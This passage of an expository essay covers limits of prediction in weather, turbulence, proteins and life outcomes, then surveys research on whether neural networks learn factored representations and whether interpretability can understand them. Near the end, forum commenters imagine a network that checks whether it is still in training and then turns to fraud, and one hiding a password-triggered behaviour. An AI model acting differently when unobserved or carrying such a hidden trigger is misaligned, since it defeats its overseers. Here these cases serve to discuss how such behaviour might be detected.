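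Leaving out small, fast detail may be one reason learned models do so well. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues tested this in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) on Lorenz 96, a simple system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. In a network trained only on widely spaced values of the slow variables, errors grew about eight times more slowly than in Lorenz 96 itself. A network trained on all the variables at every time step reproduced the fast error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate than the first network's.

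The same pattern appeared in four published versions of the learned model Pangu-Weather. As the time step fell from 24 hours to 1 hour, the range of useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0 days. But the one-hour version runs its network 24 times as often, so accumulated network errors may explain part of the drop.

The fast variables affect the slow ones, so the slow variables are not a closed level. A network that is given only the slow variables can still learn the typical effect of the fast ones. When the starting state is uncertain, this can work better than tracking every fast variable, because errors in the fast variables spread.

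The limit on how far ahead weather could ever be forecast is less clear. The traditional estimate is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) adjusted GraphCast's starting states for 732 past dates to make its forecasts match the weather that followed. This reduced the error at day ten by 86 per cent. In a subset of 61 forecasts fitted over a longer period, some skill lasted for 33 days. Forecasters can't do this in real time, because the adjustment requires knowing the weather that followed.

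The same starting states reduced Pangu-Weather's errors by at most 21 per cent, so much of the adjustment probably compensated for faults in GraphCast. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) also describes earlier findings that learned models such as Pangu-Weather do not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. A forecast from such a model that stays accurate for 33 days is therefore weak evidence that the atmosphere is predictable for that long.

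### Turbulence

The molecules and flow of a gas can be modelled separately because they differ so much in scale. Air molecules at ground level travel less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre between collisions, which is far smaller than any eddy. Turbulence has no such gap in scale, because large eddies break into smaller ones, which break up in turn until viscosity converts their motion into heat. This produces eddies of every size in between, and they interact most strongly with others of similar size.

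Averaging over the small eddies doesn't give equations that describe the large ones on their own, because the equations for the averaged flow include the average of the squared velocity, which the average velocity doesn't determine. For example, velocities of 1 and 3 at neighbouring points have the same average as velocities of 2 and 2, but the average square is 5 for the first pair and 4 for the second. Engineers estimate the missing term from the averaged flow, and the estimate is often good enough for design work but never exact.

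Calculating every eddy is rarely practical. In Andrey Kolmogorov's standard theory, the number of grid points needed grows as Re^(9/4). Re is the Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in the flow. At a Reynolds number of a million, a simulation needs about 3 × 10¹³ points, and tens of thousands of time steps each time the largest eddies turn over.

The lack of a gap also affects how far ahead anyone can predict. In Kolmogorov's theory, an eddy half as large turns over in 63 per cent of the time. Suppose an error in eddies of one size spoils the eddies twice as large within one turnover of the larger eddies. An error that starts in extremely small eddies then reaches the largest after about

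1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … ≈ 2.7

of their turnover times. Reducing the initial error confines it to smaller eddies at first, but this only adds more terms to the end of the sum, and they soon become negligible. In ordinary chaos, by contrast, each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same amount of time.

*Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) discusses this stricter limit, which some physicists call the real butterfly effect. In a real fluid, viscosity sets a smallest eddy size, so the sum has a last term. But very small disturbances become comparable to thermal noise, the random motion of molecules. At that point sensitivity and missing information combine, because the flow amplifies disturbances that no forecaster could measure.

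Simple turbulent flows can still be divided into patches. In *Relative periodic orbits in spatially extended Kolmogorov turbulence*, Liu and Constante-Amores (2026) studied a two-dimensional flow driven by a regular force. They replaced 6,144 values with six linked patches of 20 variables each. The model reproduced the main structures of the flow after one Lyapunov time, but its forecasts had lost most of their accuracy after three. Without retraining, it also worked for a while on flows one to eight patches long.

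Liu and Constante-Amores also tested how much a patch depends on its surroundings. They took flow patterns that repeat over time and are active mainly in one region, cut out that region, and looked for a similar repeating pattern in a smaller area. For one pattern, they kept half of the original area, and the new pattern had a correlation of about 0.97 with the original. For another, they kept a third, and the correlation was between 0.75 and 0.86. The local pattern persisted in both cases, but the flow around it affected its details.

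This flow is two-dimensional and has a Reynolds number of only 10, so it lacks the wide range of eddy sizes that makes three-dimensional turbulence difficult. Learned models of three-dimensional turbulence often fail in a more basic way, by freezing or blowing up. *Staying on the Attractor* (2026) describes a method that trains the network on states outside the flow's normal range, using a full simulation to show what happens next. The median time to failure rose from 21 steps to 721. This measures how long the model stays stable, which is an easier test than predicting where each eddy will be.

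### The folded shape of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape. Small proteins often fold within milliseconds. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Trying ten trillion of them per second would take more than 10²⁷ years, so proteins can't find their shapes by random search.

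A computer can simulate protein folding step by step, but this takes a lot of computation. In *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (2011), Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues simulated the motion of every atom in 12 small proteins, covering between 100 microseconds and a millisecond for each protein. The proteins repeatedly folded into their known shapes. Each step covers only a few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so simulating a millisecond takes hundreds of billions of steps.

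AlphaFold, a neural network from DeepMind, predicts the final shape without following this path. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that in a blind test in 2020, the network's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. The network has 56 main layers and normally runs through them four times, however long the real protein takes to fold.

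This is possible partly because a chain can start in many different shapes and still reach the same fold, so errors in the starting state don't grow as they do in weather. Evolution has also favoured proteins that fold reliably. Predicting the motion of many interacting bodies can be inherently serial in the worst case. In 1998, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold is NP-complete even in a simplified model on a grid. But natural proteins may rarely be such hard cases.

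AlphaFold also uses information that the folding chain doesn't have. It compares the protein with related ones from other species. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded shape. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially when fewer than about 30 related sequences were available. Training on known structures also gives the network information about how other proteins folded.

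Many proteins consist of domains, sections that fold largely on their own and so can often be predicted separately. How the domains are arranged is harder to predict, especially if it depends on another molecule. Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold was much weaker on chains held in shape mainly by contacts with different chains. For these, a prediction from one chain alone lacks necessary information.

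A program can predict a protein's final shape without predicting how the protein folds into it. In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) compared the intermediate shapes produced by several prediction programs with folding experiments. The programs predicted the type of folding pathway worse than a trivial rule based on features such as chain length, and their intermediate shapes didn't match those found in experiments.

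Some proteins also have more than one stable shape. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested proteins that switch between two folds. Versions of AlphaFold found both folds for 35 per cent of the proteins whose structures were probably in their training data, but for only one of seven outside it. AlphaFold's success therefore shows a shortcut to a typical end state. Predicting rarer shapes, or the order and timing of events, is a different problem.

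### Individual lives

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when the child was 15. The teams had data on 4,242 families from the child's birth to age nine, with up to 12,942 variables for each family. The organisers tested the predictions on families whose results they had withheld.

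The organisers scored the predictions by R², which is 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions. The best scores were about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the child's perseverance, eviction, a caregiver's job loss and a caregiver's job training. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only 11 per cent smaller than it would be from predicting the average. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

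More computing is therefore unlikely to be the main remedy. The teams used many different methods but tended to make large errors on the same families. However, they all used the same data, so their shared errors don't show that these lives would be unpredictable to someone with better information.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families and divided prediction error into two parts. If Y is the outcome, X the recorded data and f(X) the prediction, the expected squared error is

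E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²].

The first term is the variation among families with identical records, which comes from events and circumstances that the survey missed or that happened after it. The second is the error in using a limited number of families to learn what the records imply. In the challenge, the training data had several times as many variables as families, so this error may have been large. A larger sample would reduce the second term but not the first.

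Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) later used a much larger dataset in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, training a transformer on detailed work and health records that cover millions of people in Denmark. One task was to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. In a test group where half had died, the model was right about 78 per cent of the time, and it did better than existing methods.

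This is a real improvement, but a balanced test group makes individual predictions look more useful than they would be in practice. Suppose 2 per cent of a population will die in the period, and the model correctly classifies 78 per cent of those who die and 78 per cent of those who survive. Of every 100 people it predicts will die, about 93 will survive.

Models of this kind are easy to build because they treat each person or family separately. This doesn't work when people's lives depend on an employer, a landlord or a neighbour whose decisions aren't in the record. Lives may also be sensitive to small accidents, since a chance meeting can change a career. Researchers can't readily separate the effects of such accidents from those of missing information, because nobody can rerun a life from a slightly different start.

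Group outcomes can be much more predictable than individual ones. If 10,000 families each had an independent 6 per cent chance of eviction, the share evicted would nearly always be between 5.5 and 6.5 per cent, even though nobody could predict which families would be evicted. Real rates vary more than this because a recession or a change in the law affects many families at once.

### The five cases compared

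| Problem | What is predicted, and how well | Memory and serial steps | Do parts separate? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky wave | The whole wave, for about 7–10 Lyapunov times | 64 networks of 5,000 units, about 350 steps; compressed models use 120 variables but fail sooner | Yes, if neighbours exchange signals at every step | Sensitivity; missing information if outside signals are hidden |
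| Weather | Large-scale patterns, for about 9–10 days | Millions of numbers and at most 40 steps for ten days if learned; 1,920 steps in ECMWF's physical model | Partly, by scale | Sensitivity; small-scale detail still needs costly simulation |
| Turbulence | Main structures of a simple flow, for about one Lyapunov time; exact eddies are much harder in three dimensions | 120 variables for the simple flow; about 3 × 10¹³ grid points at a Reynolds number of a million | Into nearby patches in simple flows; no clean division by scale | Sensitivity, unmeasured small eddies, and no known exact shortcut |
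| Protein structure | Final backbone shape, with a median error of about 1 ångström | A few hundred network layers; hundreds of billions of steps to simulate a millisecond of folding | Often into domains, unless they depend on each other or on other molecules | Missing partners or related sequences; no general shortcut for the path |
| Individual lives | Six outcomes at age 15, with R² of about 0.05–0.2 | Four variables do almost as well as thousands; little computing needed | Models treat people separately, but their lives affect each other | Missing information and limited training data; sensitivity is hard to measure |

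## Whether trained networks mirror the parts of what they predict

Training usually gives a neural network examples of a process but no information about the process's parts. If the process has separable parts, the network might learn to track each one separately or reach the same predictions in some other way. Shai and colleagues expect transformers to find the parts. Wolfram (2024), in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, argues that training instead settles on complicated computations that happen to give the right answers. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that standard training splits up what belongs together and mixes what should be separate.

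### Reading beliefs from a network

For each symbol it reads, a transformer computes a list of numbers, called activations, which each layer adjusts and passes to the next. To look for a quantity in the activations, researchers fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that comes as close to the quantity as possible, and test it on new data. In 2024, Shai, Marzen and other researchers used this method on small transformers trained only to predict the next symbol in the output of hidden Markov models such as mess3. The probes recovered an observer's belief state after each symbol, including the fractal pattern that mess3's belief states form.

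An accurate probe does not by itself show that a network learned what the probe recovers. In one experiment, Ehrlich and colleagues used probes to recover the beliefs about two interacting agents from a network's activations. The R² was at least 0.83 before training and at least 0.998 after. Probes can do well on the untrained network because recent symbols largely determine the belief, and even random layers mix those symbols in many ways that a probe can combine.

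A linear probe also cannot show whether a network stores its beliefs about the factors jointly or separately. The belief about one factor is a sum of entries in the joint belief, so the probe could read it from either form.

### Five factors behind 432 symbols

Shai and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish joint beliefs from separate ones. They ran five independent sources side by side. Three were versions of mess3, which emits one of three letters at each step, and the other two each emitted one of four. As with the earlier pair of machines, a recorder merged each set of letters into a single unmarked symbol, giving 3³ × 4² = 432 possible symbols. The main networks had four layers and 120 activations per position, and learned from sequences of eight symbols.

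Separate beliefs about these sources vary in 10 dimensions in total, while a joint belief about all of them varies in 242. Of those 242 dimensions, 135 account for 95 per cent of the variation. Shai and colleagues propose the factored world hypothesis, that transformers tend to represent the beliefs separately even when a joint belief would predict better.

Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's activations. The number fell below 10 early in training, then settled at 11. Networks with 480 activations per position gave similar results, even though they had more than enough activations to represent a joint belief. So did networks that read sequences of 33 or 101 symbols.

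A total of 11 dimensions rules out the joint belief, but it doesn't show that each source has its own. To test this, Shai and colleagues varied the letters of one source while holding the other four fixed, and measured the directions in which the activations moved. If the sources shared no directions, the number of dimensions for each source would add up to the number for all five together. The separate counts added up to 14 and the combined count was 12, so the five sets of directions were nearly, but not exactly, at right angles.

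The separation begins in the table that converts each symbol into its first activations. After training, this table used about 12 dimensions, the number needed to record the five letters separately. A choice among three letters takes two dimensions, and a choice among four takes three.

A second experiment linked the sources in a chain that still met the tensor-product condition. The activations again settled at about 10 dimensions.

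Recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a fixed number of activations forward, gave a less clear result. A simple recurrent network with 32 activations used about 10 dimensions, but one with 64 used about 16. An LSTM, a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory, already spread over extra dimensions with 32 activations. Still, probes found all five beliefs in every network, and a simple recurrent network large enough to hold the joint belief came much closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

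The way these networks produce their output may encourage separate beliefs about each source. A network's last step computes a score for each symbol as a weighted sum of activations, then turns the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials. If the sources are independent, a symbol's probability is the product of its letters' probabilities, so its score can be a sum of five contributions, one for each source. A network that represents each source in a separate set of directions can produce this sum. Nearly all language models end with the same step, so if this is part of the explanation, it should apply to them too.

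### Networks that separate too much at first

Shai and colleagues next made separate beliefs inaccurate by giving each symbol a certain probability of being replaced with a random one. An observer can't tell which symbols are false, so the right belief after each one is a mixture of the belief if the symbol was real and the belief if it wasn't. This links the sources, because if one letter in a symbol is very unlikely, the whole symbol is probably false, and the observer should also give less weight to the other four letters. Separate beliefs can't fully represent such links.

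The noise levels tested ranged from 0 to 50 per cent. At every level shown, the activations first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5 per cent noise, they stayed close to the noise-free pattern. With more noise, they slowly spread into more dimensions as training continued to reduce the error. Even at 50 per cent, the final pattern was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

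Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias towards parts. But networks also tend to learn first whatever reduces the error most, and in these processes, tracking each source separately probably removes most of the error. Networks would then learn the links between sources later because those links reduce the error less. A process like the exclusive-or, where separate beliefs about the two bits are useless, could help tell these explanations apart. If networks are biased towards the original parts, they should learn it slowly even though the joint pattern is the only one that reduces the error.

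### Changing one belief at a time

In the experiments of Ehrlich and colleagues, the parts influence each other. In one experiment, a version of mess3 and a two-state machine each received the other's symbols. Probes recovered the beliefs about both machines from the trained network with an R² of at least 0.992.

To find out whether the network used these beliefs, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the belief about one agent with one from a different sequence. They calculated how the new belief would change the final activations and added that difference to them. They then compared the network's next prediction with that of an ideal observer who had the new belief about that agent and the original belief about the other.

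The change closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the original prediction and the ideal observer's. Changing a belief only partway moved the prediction partway. At the halfway point, the network's output was 16 to 56 times closer to the ideal prediction for the halfway belief than to the one for either the original belief or the fully changed one. Many of these beliefs could not result from any real sequence, so the network can't simply have memorised the right responses.

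The method didn't always work. Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the two-state machine with a version of the source whose best predictor counts 0s, and tried both orders of the two agents. In three of the four cases, the changes closed between 69 and 90 per cent of the gap. In the fourth, for reasons they don't know, the prediction ended up farther from the target than if they had changed nothing.

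They also found that the directions from which a probe reads a belief may have little influence on the output. The changes worked only after they fitted a separate model of how beliefs determine activations. Because they made the changes after the last layer, their results show how the network turns beliefs into predictions, but not whether earlier layers update each belief separately.

Representing beliefs separately saved more dimensions when there were more agents, as the theory predicts. Ehrlich and colleagues trained networks on their message-passing hub with two to five agents. Accounting for 95 per cent of the variation in the joint beliefs takes 19 dimensions for three agents, 52 for four and 124 for five. The networks used within one dimension of the number needed for separate beliefs, which for five agents is about an eleventh of the joint number. The number of dimensions used was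 nearly identical across five training runs from different random starts, and similar across networks of different widths.

### A network that divides Sudoku by its rules

These experiments used artificial processes whose parts the researchers had built in. Sudoku is a harder case because its parts overlap. The puzzle is a nine-by-nine grid, and each row, column and three-by-three box must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. The obvious parts are the 81 cells. Earlier studies of networks trained on the board game Othello found that the networks' activations recorded the contents of each cell on the board.

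In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles. It completely solved 97.5 per cent of new puzzles. Probes for the digit in each cell were at most about 80 per cent accurate, but probes for whether a given digit was already present in a given row, column or box were perfectly accurate from the middle layers on.

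This division fits what the future of a puzzle depends on. If two unfinished grids have the same empty cells and the same digits already used in each row, column and box, they can be completed in the same ways, even if the digits are in different cells. A predictor can therefore discard the exact position of each digit, just as an epsilon-machine merges pasts that lead to the same futures.

The network also contained information about which digits could still go in each cell, but it seems to have built this from the rows, columns and boxes. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured the similarity between the probe directions for different cells, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For a given digit, two cells that shared only a row, a column or a box had a similarity of about 0.33. Cells that shared two of these had about 0.65, and cells that shared none were close to 0. These results are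 close to the 1/3, 2/3 and 0 expected if each cell's direction were an equal sum of three unrelated directions, one each for its row, column and box.

Kniazev and Fijalkow confirmed that the network used this information. When the network was about to place a digit, they changed its activations as if that digit were already in the cell's row, column and box. This changed the network's first choice in 99 per cent of cases. They also disabled three attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier positions. Each had concentrated on a group of rows or columns or on one box. Disabling a head raised the network's scores for illegal digits in the region it had concentrated on, but not in a comparable region elsewhere.

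The network's last layer has separate neurons for each cell of the Sudoku puzzle. Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons there that each respond when one particular cell has only one possible digit left. Every cell has at least one such neuron, and ten cells have two. When a puzzle had two cells with only one possible digit left, disabling the neurons for one of them lowered the probability of the correct digit there by 0.59 and barely changed the score for the other cell.

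They tested only one size of network on one kind of puzzle. The training solutions also came from a program that first looks for cells with only one possible digit, which may be why the network has neurons for such cells.

### Solutions without a visible mechanism

Wolfram studied systems simple enough to display in full. One of them, the rule array, is like a cellular automaton, except that each cell can follow either of two rules, and the choice can vary by place and step. In one example, the two rules were 4 and 146, and the goal was a pattern that starts from one black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. Wolfram switched the rule at one random place at a time and kept each change that didn't make the result worse.

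This method easily found arrays that reached the goal, and each run found a different one. A few were simple, but most relied on complicated behaviour with no mechanism that Wolfram could identify. A much simpler solution used the second rule at a single well-chosen place, but random changes normally missed it. Wolfram also trained arrays to compute a function from examples. One array came close to the right answers after 50,000 random changes, and it also looked disordered.

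Arrays that Wolfram designed by hand were easier to follow than those that random changes had found for the same tasks, but considerably larger. The training method also made a difference. For the lifetime problem, Wolfram started from an array with the same rule everywhere and made the single most helpful change at each step. This led to a slow solution that he calls "mechanical", but the same method got stuck on the function problem.

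Kumar and colleagues compared neural networks that draw the same images but were made in two different ways. Each network takes the position of a point and gives its colour, so running it on every point draws a picture. Each neuron also has a value at every point, so its entire behaviour can be shown as a picture too. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing which ones should have offspring. Kumar and colleagues then trained other networks to draw the same images, including one of a skull, using gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts all of a network's weights slightly to reduce its error.

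Although the outputs matched, the neurons' pictures were regular and built on one another in the Picbreeder networks, and disorganised in the trained networks. Kumar and colleagues call this disorganised structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. For example, changing a person's hair colour in a generated image might also change the leaves in the background. They call the opposite a unified factored representation. The Picbreeder networks come close to this, and changing their weights was much more likely to vary the image in a meaningful way than changing the trained networks' weights.

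They hypothesize that networks trained towards one fixed objective tend to become fractured and entangled. They expect this from evolutionary methods with a fixed objective too, not only from gradient descent. Wolfram trained his arrays towards a fixed target by making random changes, and the results fit that expectation. Picbreeder's users had no fixed target. They may also have unknowingly selected for tidy networks, because a network that varies in meaningful ways is more likely to have offspring that people want to keep.

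Two papers from November 2026 develop the idea. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* studies whether networks with unified factored representations keep old abilities when they learn new ones. It also argues that most current training methods probably produce fractured representations, because unified factored solutions are rare among all the networks that solve a problem. *Are UFOs Real?* adds a second training goal that rewards regular patterns inside the network, to try to produce structure like Picbreeder's.

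### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Training data | Training method | Where researchers looked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shai and colleagues | New sequences from five sources | Gradient descent | Directions across many activations | Nearly separate beliefs |
| Ehrlich and colleagues | New sequences from interacting agents | Gradient descent | Directions, with changes to single beliefs | Separate beliefs, though changes failed for some processes |
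| Kniazev and Fijalkow | 2.7 million solved puzzles | Gradient descent | Directions, attention heads and neurons | Rows, columns and boxes, then cells |
| Kumar and colleagues | One image per network | Gradient descent, compared with breeding | Single neurons | Disorganised after gradient descent, regular after breeding |
| Wolfram | One target lifetime, or examples of a function | Mostly random changes | Every cell | Usually no identifiable mechanism |

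The training method alone can't explain the difference. Gradient descent produced both the separate beliefs and the disorganised images, and random changes produced both Wolfram's arrays and Picbreeder's regular networks.

The data are a more likely explanation. Shai and colleagues' networks were trained on constantly changing combinations of the five letters. There are about 10²¹ possible sequences of eight symbols, far too many to learn one by one, so treating the letters separately makes the task much easier. A network that learns a single image gains less from treating parts separately. For example, it can fit the left and right halves of a symmetrical image in different ways and still have no error. Wolfram's result shows that training doesn't necessarily find a simple mechanism when one exists. It doesn't contradict the factored world hypothesis, because his lifetime problem has no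 hidden parts.

The researchers also looked for different things. Wolfram, like Kumar and colleagues, inspected one neuron at a time. Ten directions spread across 120 activations can look disordered that way, so this method could miss the kind of separation that Shai and colleagues found. Conversely, counting dimensions in the last layer doesn't show whether a network computes each belief once or by several different mechanisms, so a network could be factored without being unified.

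The Sudoku network may be an example. It separates rows, columns and boxes cleanly, but it has at least one neuron per cell to detect when only one digit is possible there. By Kumar and colleagues' standard, this splits one concept into 81 pieces. Part of the reason may be that the network's design gives it no obvious way to apply one detector to every cell.

These experiments reveal least about the effect of network size. Shai and colleagues' main network has roughly 0.8 million weights and the Sudoku network about 43 million, while even small language models have billions. Making the transformers four times as wide didn't change the separation, but fourfold is a narrow range. Shai and colleagues expect large models to separate more, because a joint belief about everything in their training data could never fit in the network. But text leaves out many of the signals that pass between the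 people and events it describes, and hiding signals made Ehrlich and colleagues' networks use more dimensions.

### Tests on text and on large language models

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used more realistic data by adding a known hidden variable to ordinary-looking text. While a language model wrote 400,000 short documents, Jerpelea pushed its activations slightly in one of eight directions arranged in a ring. The direction changed at random, about every 20 words or word fragments, to one of its two neighbours on the ring. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million weights on the text alone.

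Probes recovered the ideal observer's belief about the current direction with an R² of 0.49. This is well below the values for artificial processes, and much of it doesn't depend on the network having learned how the direction changes. A second network, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents. The two networks did equally well before the first change of direction in each document, when knowing about the ring doesn't help, so the gap of 0.08 probably reflects what the first network learned about the ring.

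The first network's activations also reflected the ring. Jerpelea averaged them for each of the eight directions, using only text before the first change so that traces of a previous direction couldn't create a ring by themselves. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight items in a ring, the true order fitted the averages best. So the network had picked out one weak hidden variable from everything else that affects text, but the experiment didn't test whether it represented that variable separately from the rest.

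Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six open language models with up to about nine billion weights. They gave each model 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model and did no further training. The 40 hidden Markov models came from four families. They designed three of the families for the study, so those are unlikely to have been in the language models' training data. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

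After that point, probes recovered the belief state with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the language model and the process. When Balcells and colleagues shuffled the beliefs so that they no longer matched the activations, the R² was extremely low. They also replaced the part of the activations the probes identified. Predictions stayed about as good when the replacement represented the correct belief, but became much worse when it represented an unrelated one.

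The language models often predicted less accurately than the information in their activations allowed. The model with nine billion weights was typically about as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters, though matching it on some processes would take as many as eleven. The smallest model did no better on several processes than a predictor that uses only the last letter. Balcells and colleagues had chosen processes that the language models could predict well, so the results don't show how often a model forms such beliefs.

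In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied concepts that a language model had learned from ordinary text. They asked the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers lay on a loop in the order of the week. When they moved the activations along the loop from one day to another, the model's answer passed through the days in between. When they moved the activations in a straight line, the answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes became an unrelated word.

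These studies show that large models can hold belief states, and that their activations can reflect the structure of a concept they learned from text. But Balcells and colleagues used one process at a time, and Wurgaft and colleagues used one concept at a time, so neither tested whether a large model keeps two things separate when it has to track both. Ehrlich and colleagues name pretrained language models as their next step. Researchers could start by giving such a model the merged output of two unrelated hidden Markov models, counting the dimensions it uses, and checking whether changing its belief about one also changes its predictions about the other.

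## Whether a powerful predictor can be taken apart and understood

A common argument for studying the insides of large neural networks has three plausible steps, but neither the second nor the third follows from the one before it. The first is that many processes consist of nearly independent parts. The second is that a network that predicts such a process well should therefore contain a module for each part. The third is that people can then find the modules, study them one at a time and so come to understand the whole network.

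A modular process doesn't always produce a modular predictor. Training may produce a predictor without clean parts, as it did in Wolfram's rule arrays. If a predictor doesn't see the signals that pass between the parts of the process, its beliefs about those parts may be entangled, so even a perfect predictor can fail to divide into the same parts.

People may also fail to understand a module they have found. Suppose a network contains a module that runs rule 110 for a thousand steps. A researcher could isolate it and write down the rule's eight-entry table, but would still have to run it to learn its output. Another module might be a table of a million arbitrary entries, and isolating it would explain almost nothing, even if it were completely separate from the rest of the network.

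Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain networks by their internal workings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the field can succeed only if people can understand the algorithms that let a network handle data it has never seen. They call this conjecture the "principle of explanatory optimism" and don't claim to have proved it. They also link understanding to compression, because a good explanation reproduces many observations from a short description. But they point out that a zip file is also a compressed description, and it isn't obviously easier to understand than the original.

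### From irreducibility to opacity

A forum post, *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), argues that computational irreducibility makes this optimism unrealistic for very capable AI systems. It compares an AI system in a complicated environment to an ecosystem. Ecologists it quotes consider ecosystems irreducible because nobody can list in advance which features of the surroundings will matter, many species interact, and organisms create new conditions as they live. If AI systems are similar, the most efficient way to predict what one will do in an environment is to run it there, and knowing its internal details provides no shortcut.

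According to the post, coarse models can make reliable predictions, but these are likely to be narrow. One of its examples is Fisher's principle in biology, which predicts that most sexually reproducing species have about as many male as female offspring. The prediction is precise but covers only one of an animal's many traits. The post therefore favors simple safety measures that don't depend on a system's internal details, such as limiting the actions it can take. As a warning, the post cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion effort to simulate the brain from its neurons up, which almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted.

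Dean W. Ball (2024), in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, reaches a similar conclusion from how training works. Ball calls networks emergent orders, meaning organised systems that nobody designed, such as markets. Training searches a vast range of possibilities for what works, and must fit more information into a network than its units could store separately. Ball expects that parts of the trained network will have no explanation people can follow. Ball also cites Wolfram's view that training limited to understandable solutions couldn't use irreducible processes and would probably be much less successful. Still, Ball thinks engineers can make networks fairly predictable, and concludes only that laws shouldn't demand perfect explanations.

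People can know how a system works without knowing what it will do. Rule 30 takes about a minute to learn, but nobody knows a shortcut for computing the millionth value of its middle column. Irreducibility would therefore limit what people could predict from a network's internal workings, but it wouldn't show that those workings can't be understood.

The arguments also rest on analogies with ecosystems, brains and markets rather than on a proof that networks are irreducible. A language model produces a single word in a fixed number of serial steps, so irreducibility is less plausible in that case than when the model writes thousands of words of reasoning or acts for days in an environment that responds to it.

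### Predicting every output and answering a coarse question

In the discussion under the 2022 post, a commenter named Erik agreed that nobody will predict an advanced system's behaviour in detail without running it, but argued that researchers may not need to. Someone who knew roughly how AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, searches for winning positions could predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict each of its moves without running it.

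Erik gave a similar example about safety, in which researchers might find a computation that seems to check whether the system is still in a training environment. If they changed the check's result and the system began trying to defraud people, they would have learned something important without predicting its ordinary behaviour. Erik admitted that the example was unrealistically optimistic, but he did not think irreducibility ruled it out. Another commenter, Beth, pointed out that people make useful predictions about one another from each other's goals, habits and knowledge, even though brains are at least as complicated as these systems.

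The post's author agreed that such predictions are useful, but doubted that researchers could rely on signs of intent found inside a network once it was in an unfamiliar environment. Another commenter replied that the author sometimes asked for predictions that are likely to hold and sometimes for ones that are guaranteed to. No science outside fundamental physics offers that guarantee. Coarse models carry over to new situations well in chemistry and badly in ecology. Networks are complicated, like ecosystems, but experiments on them are easy to repeat, as in chemistry, so it is hard to know in advance how well coarse models of them will carry over. The same commenter objected that irreducibility treats how hard a system is to predict as a yes-or-no property, when it is a matter of degree.

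This objection is strong, and it fits Tabatabaei Ghomi's point that irreducibility rules out prediction only by the strictest standards. Someone deciding whether to study a network's internal workings needs to know how accurate an answer they can get for a given amount of effort, and the formal definition doesn't specify that.

Some coarse questions are still hard. Whether a program will ever halt is a yes-or-no question, but no algorithm can answer it for every program. Or suppose a network behaves well unless its input contains a secret 128-bit password. There are far too many possible passwords to try one by one. If a few units compare the input with the password, researchers might find those units much sooner by looking inside the network, but if the comparison is spread over the whole network, finding it could also be very hard.

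Some questions also can't be answered from the network alone, however well a researcher understands it. One commenter argued that even a reliable test for deception would miss harms that arise only through a system's long interaction with the rest of the world.

### What counts as finding a part

Researchers who take networks apart usually look for circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a network as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads, and whose edges are the direct connections between them. A circuit is a small part of this graph. It is faithful for a task if the network behaves the same way when researchers switch off the rest of the graph or fix it at its average values.

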